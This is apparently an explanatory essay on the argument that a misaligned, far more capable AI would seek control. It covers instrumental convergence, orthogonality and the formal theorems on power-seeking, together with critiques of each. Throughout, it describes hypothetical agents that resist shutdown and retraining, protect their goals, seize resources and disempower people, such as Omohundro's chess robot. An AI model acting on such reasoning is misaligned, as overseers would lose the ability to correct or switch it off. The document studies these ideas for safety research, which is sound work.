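# The argument that a much smarter AI with misaligned goals would first seek control

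## What the argument says and where it came from

People who worry about artificial intelligence have long feared that someone might build machines far more capable than humans and then lose control of them. In the best-known modern argument for this fear, a very capable machine pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Control over events would help with almost any such goal, so the argument concludes that the machine would try to get control before doing much else, and that it would succeed. The machine need not be hostile, broken or programmed to want power. Researchers have worked on this argument in earnest since about 2008, though parts of it are much older. It is the main reason some of them think advanced AI could end in human extinction, or in people permanently losing their say over the future.

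### The terms

Here, an *agent* is a system that makes plans and acts to bring about outcomes in the world. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the example of someone who wants to be in New York and therefore buys a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. A thermostat is not an agent in this sense because it has no model of the world and makes no plans. Computer scientists often use the word more loosely. For example, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook, counts thermostats as agents in *If We Succeed* (2022).

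An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps with something else. Few people care about tax returns for their own sake. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with most other things they want.

A *misaligned goal* is a goal of an AI that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI to an employee who steals from the company, who may be very skilled but uses that skill for something the company does not want. Ordinary failure is more like an employee giving a bad presentation because they lack skill. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed in this ordinary way.

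*Power* is an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Savings, good health and a large circle of friends all give a person power, whatever she later decides to do with her life. *Control* is enough power to settle important outcomes even when people resist. The richest household in a village has power, but if it also owns the only well and can stop anyone from digging another, it controls the water. A *takeover* happens when an AI gains control against the will of the people who held it.

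The *capability gap* is how far an AI exceeds the people and institutions that could oppose it, in planning, research, persuasion and other skills that affect outcomes. A chess program far exceeds every human, but only at chess. The relevant comparison is with governments, companies and security teams that have their own computers, which are much harder to exceed than one clever person.

### The six steps

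With these terms the argument comes out as follows.

1. *Gap.* An AI becomes far more capable than the people who might oppose it.
2. *Agency.* The AI plans towards outcomes in the world.
3. *Wrong goals.* Some of its goals are misaligned.
4. *Usefulness.* Control would help with almost any such goal.
5. *Priority.* Taking control early beats pursuing the goal directly, cooperating with people or asking them for help.
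6. *Success.* The gap is large enough for the AI to get control.

In one of Bostrom's examples, a highly capable AI has a single final goal, to calculate the digits of pi. The example assumes Gap, Agency and Wrong goals. Control would help the AI because more computers would let it calculate more digits, and people might otherwise unplug it or change its goal. But it could also keep calculating on the hardware it has, or do useful work for people in return for more. Bostrom's conclusion is conditional: such an AI might behave well for as long as good behaviour yields the most digits, and would turn on people once it expected more digits from destroying them. Priority is the claim that a capable enough AI would favour seeking control early on. Success is the claim that the AI would be right about its chances.

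Usefulness and Priority are easy to confuse. Even if something is useful for nearly every goal, it may not be worth fighting to get it first. Money helps with almost any plan, yet most people do not put off marriage, friendship and work they enjoy until they have made a fortune.

Other writers divide the argument differently. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, divides the danger into two claims, that a misaligned superintelligence would have a motive to disempower humanity and that it would be able to. A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task that matters. Carlsmith also has six premises, but they differ from the six above. His first roughly combines Gap and Agency, though it requires only that the AI outperform the best humans at some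 set of tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. He then adds a premise about incentives to build such systems, and his last premise is that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept every step listed above and still dispute that value judgement.

### Wrong goals and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that a possible agent can combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. He uses it to answer a natural objection to the third step, that a machine clever enough to outwit the human race would see that covering the planet with computers to calculate pi is stupid.

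Much of the argument depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill does not determine which ends a system pursues. Russell illustrates this in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

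David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire supports the thesis. If he is right, a machine could learn every fact without acquiring any new final goals. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume. Even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning is what would make an agent dangerous.

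Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system cannot hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, both as idealised mathematical constructions and as physical machines.

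The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program able to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it would have to understand that it was causing those people problems. Russell replies that it may well understand this, but that the understanding changes nothing unless avoiding such problems is among its goals. This seems logically right, since a machine can know about a harm without caring about it. Brooks could still make a more modest claim, that the training which teaches a machine what people mean will also tend to make it act accordingly. The orthogonality thesis doesn't answer that claim, because it is about which machines are possible, not which ones developers are likely to get.

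The orthogonality thesis alone does not establish the argument's third step, that the AI would have the wrong goals. Under the thesis, a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is just as possible as one devoted to calculating pi. Bostrom accepts that designers might deliberately build the benevolent kind. He adds that the pi-calculator is probably easier to build, but this is a separate claim about engineering, and the third step depends on claims of this kind.

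Russell and MIRI give the two main explanations of how an AI could end up with misaligned goals. Russell argues that people cannot write down everything they care about completely and correctly, so a machine that competently pursues the objective they did write down will harm whatever they left out. MIRI sees a more basic problem, which is that developers have no reliable way to give an AI any particular goal. Modern AI systems are neural networks shaped by an automatic training process that rewards certain outputs, and MIRI thinks this process can't reliably instil the goal developers choose. Its main analogy is evolution, which selected human beings for reproductive success but produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food, a taste that served them well until they invented junk food. Better ways of conveying what people want would help a lot if Russell is right, but if MIRI is right,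 developers could state the perfect goal and still end up with a machine that pursues something else.

MIRI also argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. Taken alone, this shows little, because developers do not choose goals at random. They train for particular behaviour and discard systems that misbehave. The proportion of bad goals matters only if training leaves the goal largely unsettled, so the argument again depends on the evolution analogy. The analogy is weak in an obvious way, because natural selection had no foresight and no one supervising it, whereas, as Carlsmith notes, people will control many aspects of how they build AI. It is unclear whether they will control enough of them, and Carlsmith also finds the comparison with evolution somewhat sobering. His own premise is easier to defend than MIRI's, because it requires only that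 well-behaved systems be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to deploy.

### From Turing to MIRI

Alan Turing stated the conclusion long before anyone made the argument for it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and added, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." He goes directly from Gap to Success. Russell believes Turing had in mind machines with fixed, misaligned objectives, which is a generous reading because the remark is consistent with it but does not require it.

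In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could become much smarter than people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain why it might not be docile.

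The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a more or less complete version of the Usefulness step in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example was a robot that exists only to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so unless its designers are very careful, it will resist. It will also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Omohundro compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". His argument didn't depend on the robot's goal or on whether it ran on neural networks or theorem provers, because he thought the same pressures would act on any sufficiently powerful system that chose its actions to achieve a goal.

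Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests a humanlike urge. In 2012 he restated the idea as a thesis about instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, that would serve a wide range of final goals. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, and together they gave the argument its standard form. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to many more readers and introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

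Later versions mostly changed what the argument assumes. In 2019, Russell located the fault in the field's "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. In 2021, Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to make the argument with fewer assumptions. He did not assume that AI would maximise a mathematical function, that its abilities would increase suddenly, or that a single system would come to dominate the world; many systems seeking power separately might together disempower humanity. He also gave each premise a probability. MIRI's 2025 statement, the bluntest version, treats human extinction as the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, and calls for an international halt.

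### Who accepts it in 2026

Some of the people who run AI companies are now raising the alarm too. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Days earlier, two former safety researchers at the company had complained publicly that existential threats from AI were getting too little attention. Giving these warnings is not the same as endorsing all six steps of the argument. An AI could seize much of the internet and still lose to the governments that own the power stations, and Amodei has criticised the classic argument for assuming too single-minded an AI.

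Those who reject the argument usually dispute one step. Several of the best-known objections date from the 2010s, and Russell collected them. Against Gap, the technology writer Kevin Kelly held that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but have gained little from it. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun denied that machines would seek power or protect themselves unless someone built in such urges. The usual reply is Omohundro's chess robot, which protects itself without any urge to live. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, likened the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That objection was about timing, and the progress of the past few years has greatly weakened it.

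Some people who doubt this argument are still very worried about AI. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen observes that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He thinks the basic danger is the power that such technology would confer, whether or not it escapes human control.

### Two neighbouring worries

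Nielsen's concern overlaps with the fear that people will use AI to seize power. A general with an obedient army of machines could overthrow a government even if the argument's claims about misaligned goals were false. Work that makes AI reliably do as it is told removes the danger of misaligned AI but can make such a coup easier.

The other worry is that people lose control gradually. A bank lets an AI decide on loans because it does so more accurately than the staff. A ministry does the same with its budget, and a court with its sentencing. Each decision is sensible, but after thirty years nobody understands the system well enough to take back control. People would have lost control without any AI seeking it, so this worry does not depend on Usefulness or Priority. Carlsmith considers only disempowerment that AI systems impose on people, and says he is not assuming that humans should always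 keep power. He also contrasts an AI that seeks power with a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread and does not respond to efforts to contain it.

Real cases might not fit just one of these stories. A misaligned AI could get its way by helping the ambitious general, or by being so useful that the ministries hand over their decisions one at a time. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable before it strikes. To people in the ministries, that would look much like the gradual story until quite late.

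## Why control would help with almost any goal

The fourth step of the argument, Usefulness, needs very little theory. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) uses a single sentence to describe the chess robot that won't let anyone switch it off. His nine-year-old nephew understood it and explained it to friends. Adult audiences had more trouble, and at some of his lectures people stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

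The nephew was right about the chess robot. It is much less obvious that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal, or that an AI with a reason to stay switched on would also have a reason to control what people do.

### What almost any agent could use

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sorts drives into four groups: self-protection, acquiring resources, efficiency and self-improvement. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that an agent acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it. He derives all four groups from the assumption that the agent maximises *expected utility*, which means it picks the action whose possible outcomes it values most on average, weighting each outcome by its probability.

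The chess robot gives a very low score to a future without chess. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it does better by stopping the roboticist permanently, and a goal that is only about chess gives it no reason to avoid murder. Money is useful to the robot because it can buy chess books and tutors. The robot should also improve itself early, since developing a faster search algorithm takes effort once but helps in every later game. Acquiring resources early likewise lets it use them for longer and keeps others from having them.

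Bostrom's list has five items, and he says more about when each one doesn't apply. The first is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, whether or not it values its own existence. But software can copy itself, so a program may have little reason to protect any particular copy as long as another with the same goal survives.

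Bostrom thinks keeping one's final goals is in a sense more basic than survival. An agent is more likely to work for a goal tomorrow if it still has the goal then. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. But an agent might sometimes have reason to change its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will deal with it, or a taste for revenge so that they will leave it alone. People sometimes decide to have a child expecting to come to care about the child in a way they don't yet.

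The third item is better thinking, which leads to better decisions. It also takes time and effort, and an agent with good advisers may not need much of it. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. At the other extreme, an agent that could become the first superintelligence, and so shape the whole future, would value better thinking very highly. The last two items are better technology, which produces more from the same inputs, and resources such as matter and energy, which good enough technology could turn into almost anything.

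### From the list to control

People can interfere with all five of these items, even though none of the items mentions people. They can switch the AI off. They can retrain it, which may be worse for its present goal because the retrained system might work against that goal. They use land, electricity and computers that the AI could use. They can also build a rival AI with a different goal, which might interfere more effectively than people can. An agent able to decide these four matters over people's objections would have control in the sense defined earlier.

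Each threat also has a smaller remedy. A hidden backup copy helps against the off switch, for example, but people can still hunt for it. Control deals with all four threats, and with others that the agent has not foreseen. Like insurance, it is worth more to an agent with a lot to lose and a real chance of losing it.

### Paperclips, a proof and a warm room

Suppose three AI agents are all far more capable than people. One has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, another of proving a particular conjecture, and the third of keeping a room at 21 degrees.

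For the paperclip maker, more steel, power and factories mean more paperclips, more or less indefinitely. If people shut it down in its first year, they would prevent all its later production, which could be nearly all the paperclips it would ever have made. Bostrom thinks it would keep benefiting from more resources until the expansion of the universe had carried the remaining matter out of reach. One successful self-copying space probe could start the process, so the AI would use very few resources compared with what it gained. He grants that for an agent without such technology, gathering more resources may often not be worth the effort.

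An AI whose goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture might need only a few days, but more computers would let it search more possible proofs at once. It may lose all its progress if people switch it off or give its computers to another customer before it finishes. A rival mathematician could also thwart it if its goal is to be first, but not if its goal is only for somebody to prove the conjecture. Once it has found and checked a proof, further power adds almost nothing. But if the conjecture is false and the AI never finds that out, it could have reason to seek more computers indefinitely.

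An agent that has to keep a room at 21 degrees needs little more than a heater, a cooler and perhaps a generator, and a thermostat can do the job without planning anything. People might open a window, cut off the electricity or knock the building down. If the job lasts only one winter, a lock and some spare fuel will deal with most of these risks, and controlling the government would add very little.

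If the job is permanent, the AI has more reason to seek control, because over thousands of years the building will face wars, earthquakes and many owners. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about one small region of space would have reason to gather resources from far outside it. The agent could use them to calculate better ways of running the region and to build stronger defences around it. The extra benefit would keep shrinking, but he expects the effort of gathering resources to keep falling too, so the agent might never have a reason to stop.

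The subject of a goal matters surprisingly little to whether control would help an agent achieve it. Looking after a room could keep an agent busy for longer than proving a theorem, depending on how long the goal lasts and whether any result would fully satisfy it.

### Goals that seem to escape

Giving an agent a goal it can finish may not stop it from acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again in case it made a mistake, then test the equipment it used for counting, and so on. Each test adds less expected utility than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility doesn't stop when the result is good enough. If no other action has higher expected utility, it will keep testing and keep acquiring resources for more tests.

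This reply assumes that acquiring extra resources doesn't require the agent to sacrifice anything it cares about, as Bostrom acknowledges. If the agent is already 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded, even perfect certainty would raise its chance of success by only one in a million. If seizing more computers creates a greater than one-in-a-million risk that somebody will melt down the paperclips, the agent does better to leave things alone. The calculation changes if people were likely to melt them down anyway, because control would then remove one risk as well as create another. Bostrom's reply therefore shows that a finite task does not guarantee restraint, but not that an agent with a finite task would usually want control.

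Designers could also change how the agent scores its options. An agent that stops once it is 99% sure that it has achieved its goal has no reason to keep testing, though nothing in its goal rules out a drastic method of reaching 99%. *Instrumental convergence* (2025), a reference article on the forum LessWrong, gives a stronger exception: an agent that is penalized for side effects, and whose task needs only limited space, time and effort, should take only the resources it needs. The article warns that designers must build such an agent deliberately, and that if they fail, the usual incentives apply.

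A short deadline weakens an AI's reason to seek control. An AI that has to win a chess game in the next ten minutes has no time to overthrow anyone and no use for power afterwards. A deadline five years away offers much less protection, because it leaves time to gain power and use it. Even a short deadline can encourage theft if the AI needs steel and stealing it is quicker than ordering it.

Goals about the agent's own conduct are a more serious problem for the Usefulness step. Extra resources do not usually help anyone refrain from stealing, and many ways of getting them would break the rule. The exact wording matters, though. "Do not lie now" gives an agent no use for control. "Tell as few lies as possible over your lifetime" gives it a reason to stop people from retraining it into a liar, even if it has to tell one lie to do so. (How far an AI might have scruples, or several competing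 values, depends on what kind of agent it is.)

Even an agent whose only goal is for someone to switch it off can have reasons to seek control. It has no interest in surviving, and it normally needs no power because people can easily switch it off. But if they refuse because it is doing useful work, power over them would help, and so would frightening them into switching it off. If it wants to stay off forever, it also has a reason to make sure beforehand that nobody can turn it on again.

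*Instrumental convergence* allows for cases like these by treating the claim as a default. It proposes calling a strategy convergent if, intuitively, the best plans for at least 90% of goals would include it. The 90% figure is a threshold for using the term and doesn't come from a count of goals, which would require deciding how much weight to give each possible goal.

### Sharadin on promoting a goal

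In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin says he thinks the informal case depends on leaving the word "promotes" vague. Sharadin reads Bostrom as claiming that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. On the most natural reading, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, and the obvious baseline for comparison is the agent doing nothing. Sharadin's counterexample is Artie, who will get a job at Princeton as long as he does nothing. Doing nothing plainly promotes Artie's goal, but this definition implies that it doesn't, because doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

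Sharadin proposes always naming the alternative. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given A than given B. Once an alternative is specified, Sharadin argues, Bostrom's claim is either harmless or false. Having extreme resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but few agents will ever face that choice. Similarly, cooking and eating people rather than poison would serve almost any goal Brett might have, but that is a reason to avoid Brett only if those are his only two options. It would be frightening if an agent had reason to pursue extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but many goals give no such reason. A dollar buys a stick of gum as surely as a million dollars does, and a person who wants to be middle class can fail by getting too rich.

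Sharadin also considers a different account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. Owning a mountain of steel doesn't make the world any more like one in which the agent has counted the sand on a beach. This is true, but on that account alone it is hard to see how buying flour promotes baking a cake. As Sharadin notes, the account's defenders typically add probability back in, so his argument must rest mostly on the comparison between extreme and moderate resources.

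One possible reply draws on Bostrom's idea of endless checking. The shop may have raised its prices, or the dollar may be forged, so having a million dollars would make getting the gum very slightly more likely. Bostrom's claim would then be technically true, but almost any drawback would outweigh such a weak reason to get the money. Sharadin suspects that such reasons are usually extremely weak.

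A better reply is that the argument was always mainly about agents that can use more of nearly everything, such as the one calculating pi. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown such open-ended goals to be common among the goals a superintelligence could have. He adds that even for an agent with such a goal, pursuing a fortune is different from having one, because the pursuit is difficult and can go badly wrong. He would happily have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them.

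The first answer is a fair criticism of any argument based on the whole range of possible goals. It has less force against an argument about the goals that companies will train into their systems, since they don't pick those at random. The second is right about people, who can spend their whole lives chasing a fortune. But an AI that was far enough ahead of people in capability might be able to seek control with little effort or risk. In that case, Sharadin's objection applies less to Usefulness than to the next two steps, Priority and Success, which depend on control being worth the effort and risk of seeking it.

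### The timing problem

Another objection targets the second item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby neglect any means its goals require. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight. She paints all day without pressing it. On the second day the wall is half finished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she is not neglecting anything she wants. They conclude that she is never irrational about means.

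A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper argues that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses it. The paper anticipates this objection and answers that the failure itself comes later, when she no longer has the goal. The critic replies that neglecting a necessary means is irrational whether or not the agent still cares when the failure comes. The critic seems to be right. Southan grants that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and says only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid giving it up. But Marian gets nothing in exchange for giving up her goal, and she can see on the first day that there will be no blue wall if she does.

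Another way to put the dispute is to ask how an agent scores the future. Write *s*ₜ for the state of the world at time *t*, and *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) for the value of that state according to the goal the agent has at the time. With 0 standing for the moment of decision, an agent can choose the plan with the highest expected total of either

- *V*₀(*s*ₜ), which judges every future state by the present goal, or
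- *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), which judges each future state by whatever goal the agent will have by then.

An agent that uses the first rule presses the button, while one that uses the second has no need to. But another participant in the discussion points out that the second agent, if it could, would immediately rewrite itself to have goals that are very easy to achieve. It would then do little work for a company that wanted its wall painted.

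This participant thinks developers are likely to build agents of the first kind, partly because nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that work differently. Southan finds that plausible, but says the paper is about the narrower question of whether instrumental rationality alone would make any superintelligence, however alien, keep its goals. Philosophers disagree about that question too. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality does favour keeping one's desires in a formal model with randomly chosen desires.

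If the timing problem held for real systems, it would matter a great deal, because an AI that did not mind losing its goals would have no reason to protect them by stopping people from retraining it. People could then correct their mistakes, though the AI might still want computers and electricity in the meantime.

### Resources and control over people

An agent that wants more steel can buy some. Omohundro writes that systems will be motivated to take resources from others "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", which groups trade with theft and murder. Most people and companies acquire resources lawfully, without needing to control their suppliers.

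This reasoning gives good reason to think that more resources would help an agent with a long-lasting or open-ended goal. It also supports the claim that such an agent would be better off *having* control over people, who could otherwise interfere. But it does not establish that the agent should try to *take* control, which depends on what it would give up by trying, how likely it would be to fail, and how well it could do through trade and cooperation.

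Rory Svarc makes a similar point in *Defending Alignment* against the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who cite instrumental convergence as a reason to expect AIs to seek power. Svarc replies that the thesis doesn't establish how much power an agent will seek, or what it will give up to get it. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always pursue more. Svarc argues that predicting the destruction of humanity requires the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting what it wants, all things considered, would be to pursue power even if that meant destroying humanity.

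*Instrumental convergence* in effect accepts part of this. A strategy has to be better than the alternatives, not just helpful. For example, a $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but it makes no sense to buy one if another seller charges $400. The article applies the same test to respecting property rights, and concludes that a paperclip maximiser could make more paperclips by expanding as fast as possible without regard for law or human welfare. But that comparison assumes nobody opposes the expansion effectively. If people can fight back, respecting property rights and the law might well produce more paperclips.

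By the estimates Omohundro cites, about 4% of people are sociopaths, and laws and their enforcement usually keep them from doing harm. He wanted a similar legal system for machines, along with cooperative goals built in from the start. But the law can restrain a human sociopath because the police, the courts and everyone else are together far stronger than one person, and they might not have that advantage over a superintelligence.

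## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

The informal case for Usefulness rests on examples. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers have tried to replace those examples with theorems. The mathematics is sound, but it proves less than people sometimes suppose, and much of what it proves depends on what one chooses to count.

### Power in a simple world

Most of the theorems use a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error with numerical rewards. At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of *states* and chooses an action, which moves it to another state. The current state and the action alone determine how likely each next state is. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is whatever is on the screen, and how the player got there doesn't affect what happens next.

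Each state has a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an *optimal* policy is one that no other policy can beat. The discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1/2, a reward is worth half as much one step away as it is now, and a quarter as much two steps away. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

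Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this model to give power an exact definition. Write *R*(*s*) for the reward of state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*, γ) for the most discounted reward an agent can expect to collect if it starts in *s*. Then

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

where E stands for the average over many possible ways of assigning rewards to states. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can't do anything about it. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, so that power comes out as something like an average reward per step. An agent in a high-power state would do well on average across many goals.

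### Shut down or continue

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which puts it in one final state, or continue and choose one of *n* other final states. It stays in its final state forever, and it is so patient that only that state's reward matters. Each of the *n* + 1 final states has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Every final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and continuing is best with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). Continuing is therefore best 75% of the time if it leaves three final states to choose from, and 99% of the time if it leaves 99.

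The power of shutting down is 1/2, the average of a single draw. The power of continuing is the average of the highest of *n* draws, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). This equals the probability that continuing is best only because the draws are uniform. With another continuous distribution, the power would usually change, but the probability would not.

Like Omohundro's chess robot, this agent avoids shutdown without any urge to survive. The result depends on how much the agent values future rewards. If γ is close to 0, the agent considers only the next state, and if that state's reward is also random, shutting down and continuing are equally likely to be best.

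Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't require uniform or independent rewards. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the shutdown state and the three others in 24 ways. In six of them shutdown gets the 9, and in the other 18 the agent does better by continuing. "Most" in the theorem means that, whatever the starting rewards, at least half of the rearrangements that favour one action over the other favour the one that leaves more options. The theorem applies only if the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of the possible futures after the other.

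Shutdown usually fits this description because a system that has shut down can't do anything else. In Pac-Man, a patient player should avoid walking straight into a ghost under most ways of rewarding the possible long-run situations, even though most of those rewards look nothing like the game's real score. Keeping options open can also be harmless. The theorem suggests that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it should usually avoid breaking the vase straight away, because the robot can't undo the damage later.

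An optimal agent doesn't always move towards power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the move to the more powerful state is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

The definition also credits an agent with options it would never find. Someone holding a book of lottery tickets has a policy that picks the winner, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which measures how well an agent does with the best policy it knows. In one example, two of the five final states are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Once it has learned to reach three of the states, its power is 3/4, and once it can reach all five,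 it is 5/6. On this definition, an agent can gain power by learning, even if its surroundings don't change.

### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same counting method to reach the opposite conclusion. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. An agent that enters can move freely between them but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do outside. The theorem then implies that most reward assignments favour going in.

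Thorstad gives no figures, but we can calculate some from the toy case. If we split shutdown into *m* harmless states, each with its own random reward, there are *n* + *m* final states, and continuing is best with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). With three states outside and 27 in Dreamland, that probability is 10%, down from 75% when shutdown was a single state. The agent would now give up the outside world nine times in ten, although nothing in the outside world has changed.

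Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then offering every AI a Dreamland would easily remove the danger. They could instead answer that a sophisticated agent would see that one sheep is much like another. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for this answer but points out that it abandons the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

The answer is surely right about most real goals. A paperclip maker would value all 27 dreams equally because none of them contains a paperclip, so they would count as a single draw and the figure would go back to 75%. But this correction uses a fact about what the agent wants. Anyone who knows that the agent wants paperclips can ask whether shutting down would mean fewer paperclips, and doesn't need the theorem. The goals people give AI systems will plausibly be mostly about the outside world, where outcomes differ in ways that matter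 to those goals. But that is an extra assumption about goals, which the theorem was supposed to work without.

### Shutdown, disempowerment and relabelled rewards

Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, while the larger argument needs a claim about disempowering people. Avoiding shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

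In these theorems, power means how well placed an agent is to get what it wants. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek power in this sense in order to save the whales. He is right that the proofs don't show that an agent would pursue enough power to be catastrophic. But avoiding shutdown is more serious than he makes it sound, because if people want to switch off a machine and can't, they have already lost control of one important decision.

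His remaining objection is that the number of rearrangements favouring an action doesn't show how likely an agent is to take it. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces somebody who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Including blackmail and murder among his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

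In the toy case, too, if designers reliably give shutdown a reward of 1 and everything else less, continuing is never best, however many alternatives there are. As with MIRI's claim that most possible goals would be bad for people, the count matters only if training could almost as easily have produced the other goals. Turner and colleagues partly agree, saying that some rearrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage the bad kinds of power-seeking. This may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering and doesn't follow from the count.

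### Resources

In 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model that deals with resources directly. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the universe consists of separate regions, and a superintelligent agent adds up the utility it gets from each. At every step, the agent decides how many resources to use in each region and how many to save. Using resources can bring in new ones, depending on the region's state and what the agent does there.

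An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region strictly prefers to drain its resources if it could get more utility by using them elsewhere, even if people live there. For example, a paperclip maker with factories in one region and no interest in another would strip the second of its steel as long as it gained more resources than it used.

This comes closer to what the larger argument needs, because the agent's gain can now be somebody else's loss. But the model assumes that the agent can usefully move resources between regions, and the worrying case also requires that the agent not care about the region where people live. Nobody in the model can organise a defence either, because what happens in a region depends only on its present state and what the agent does there, so people in one region can't fight back in another. We can therefore learn little from the model about whether taking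 people's resources would be worth a fight.

### Agents that are not optimal

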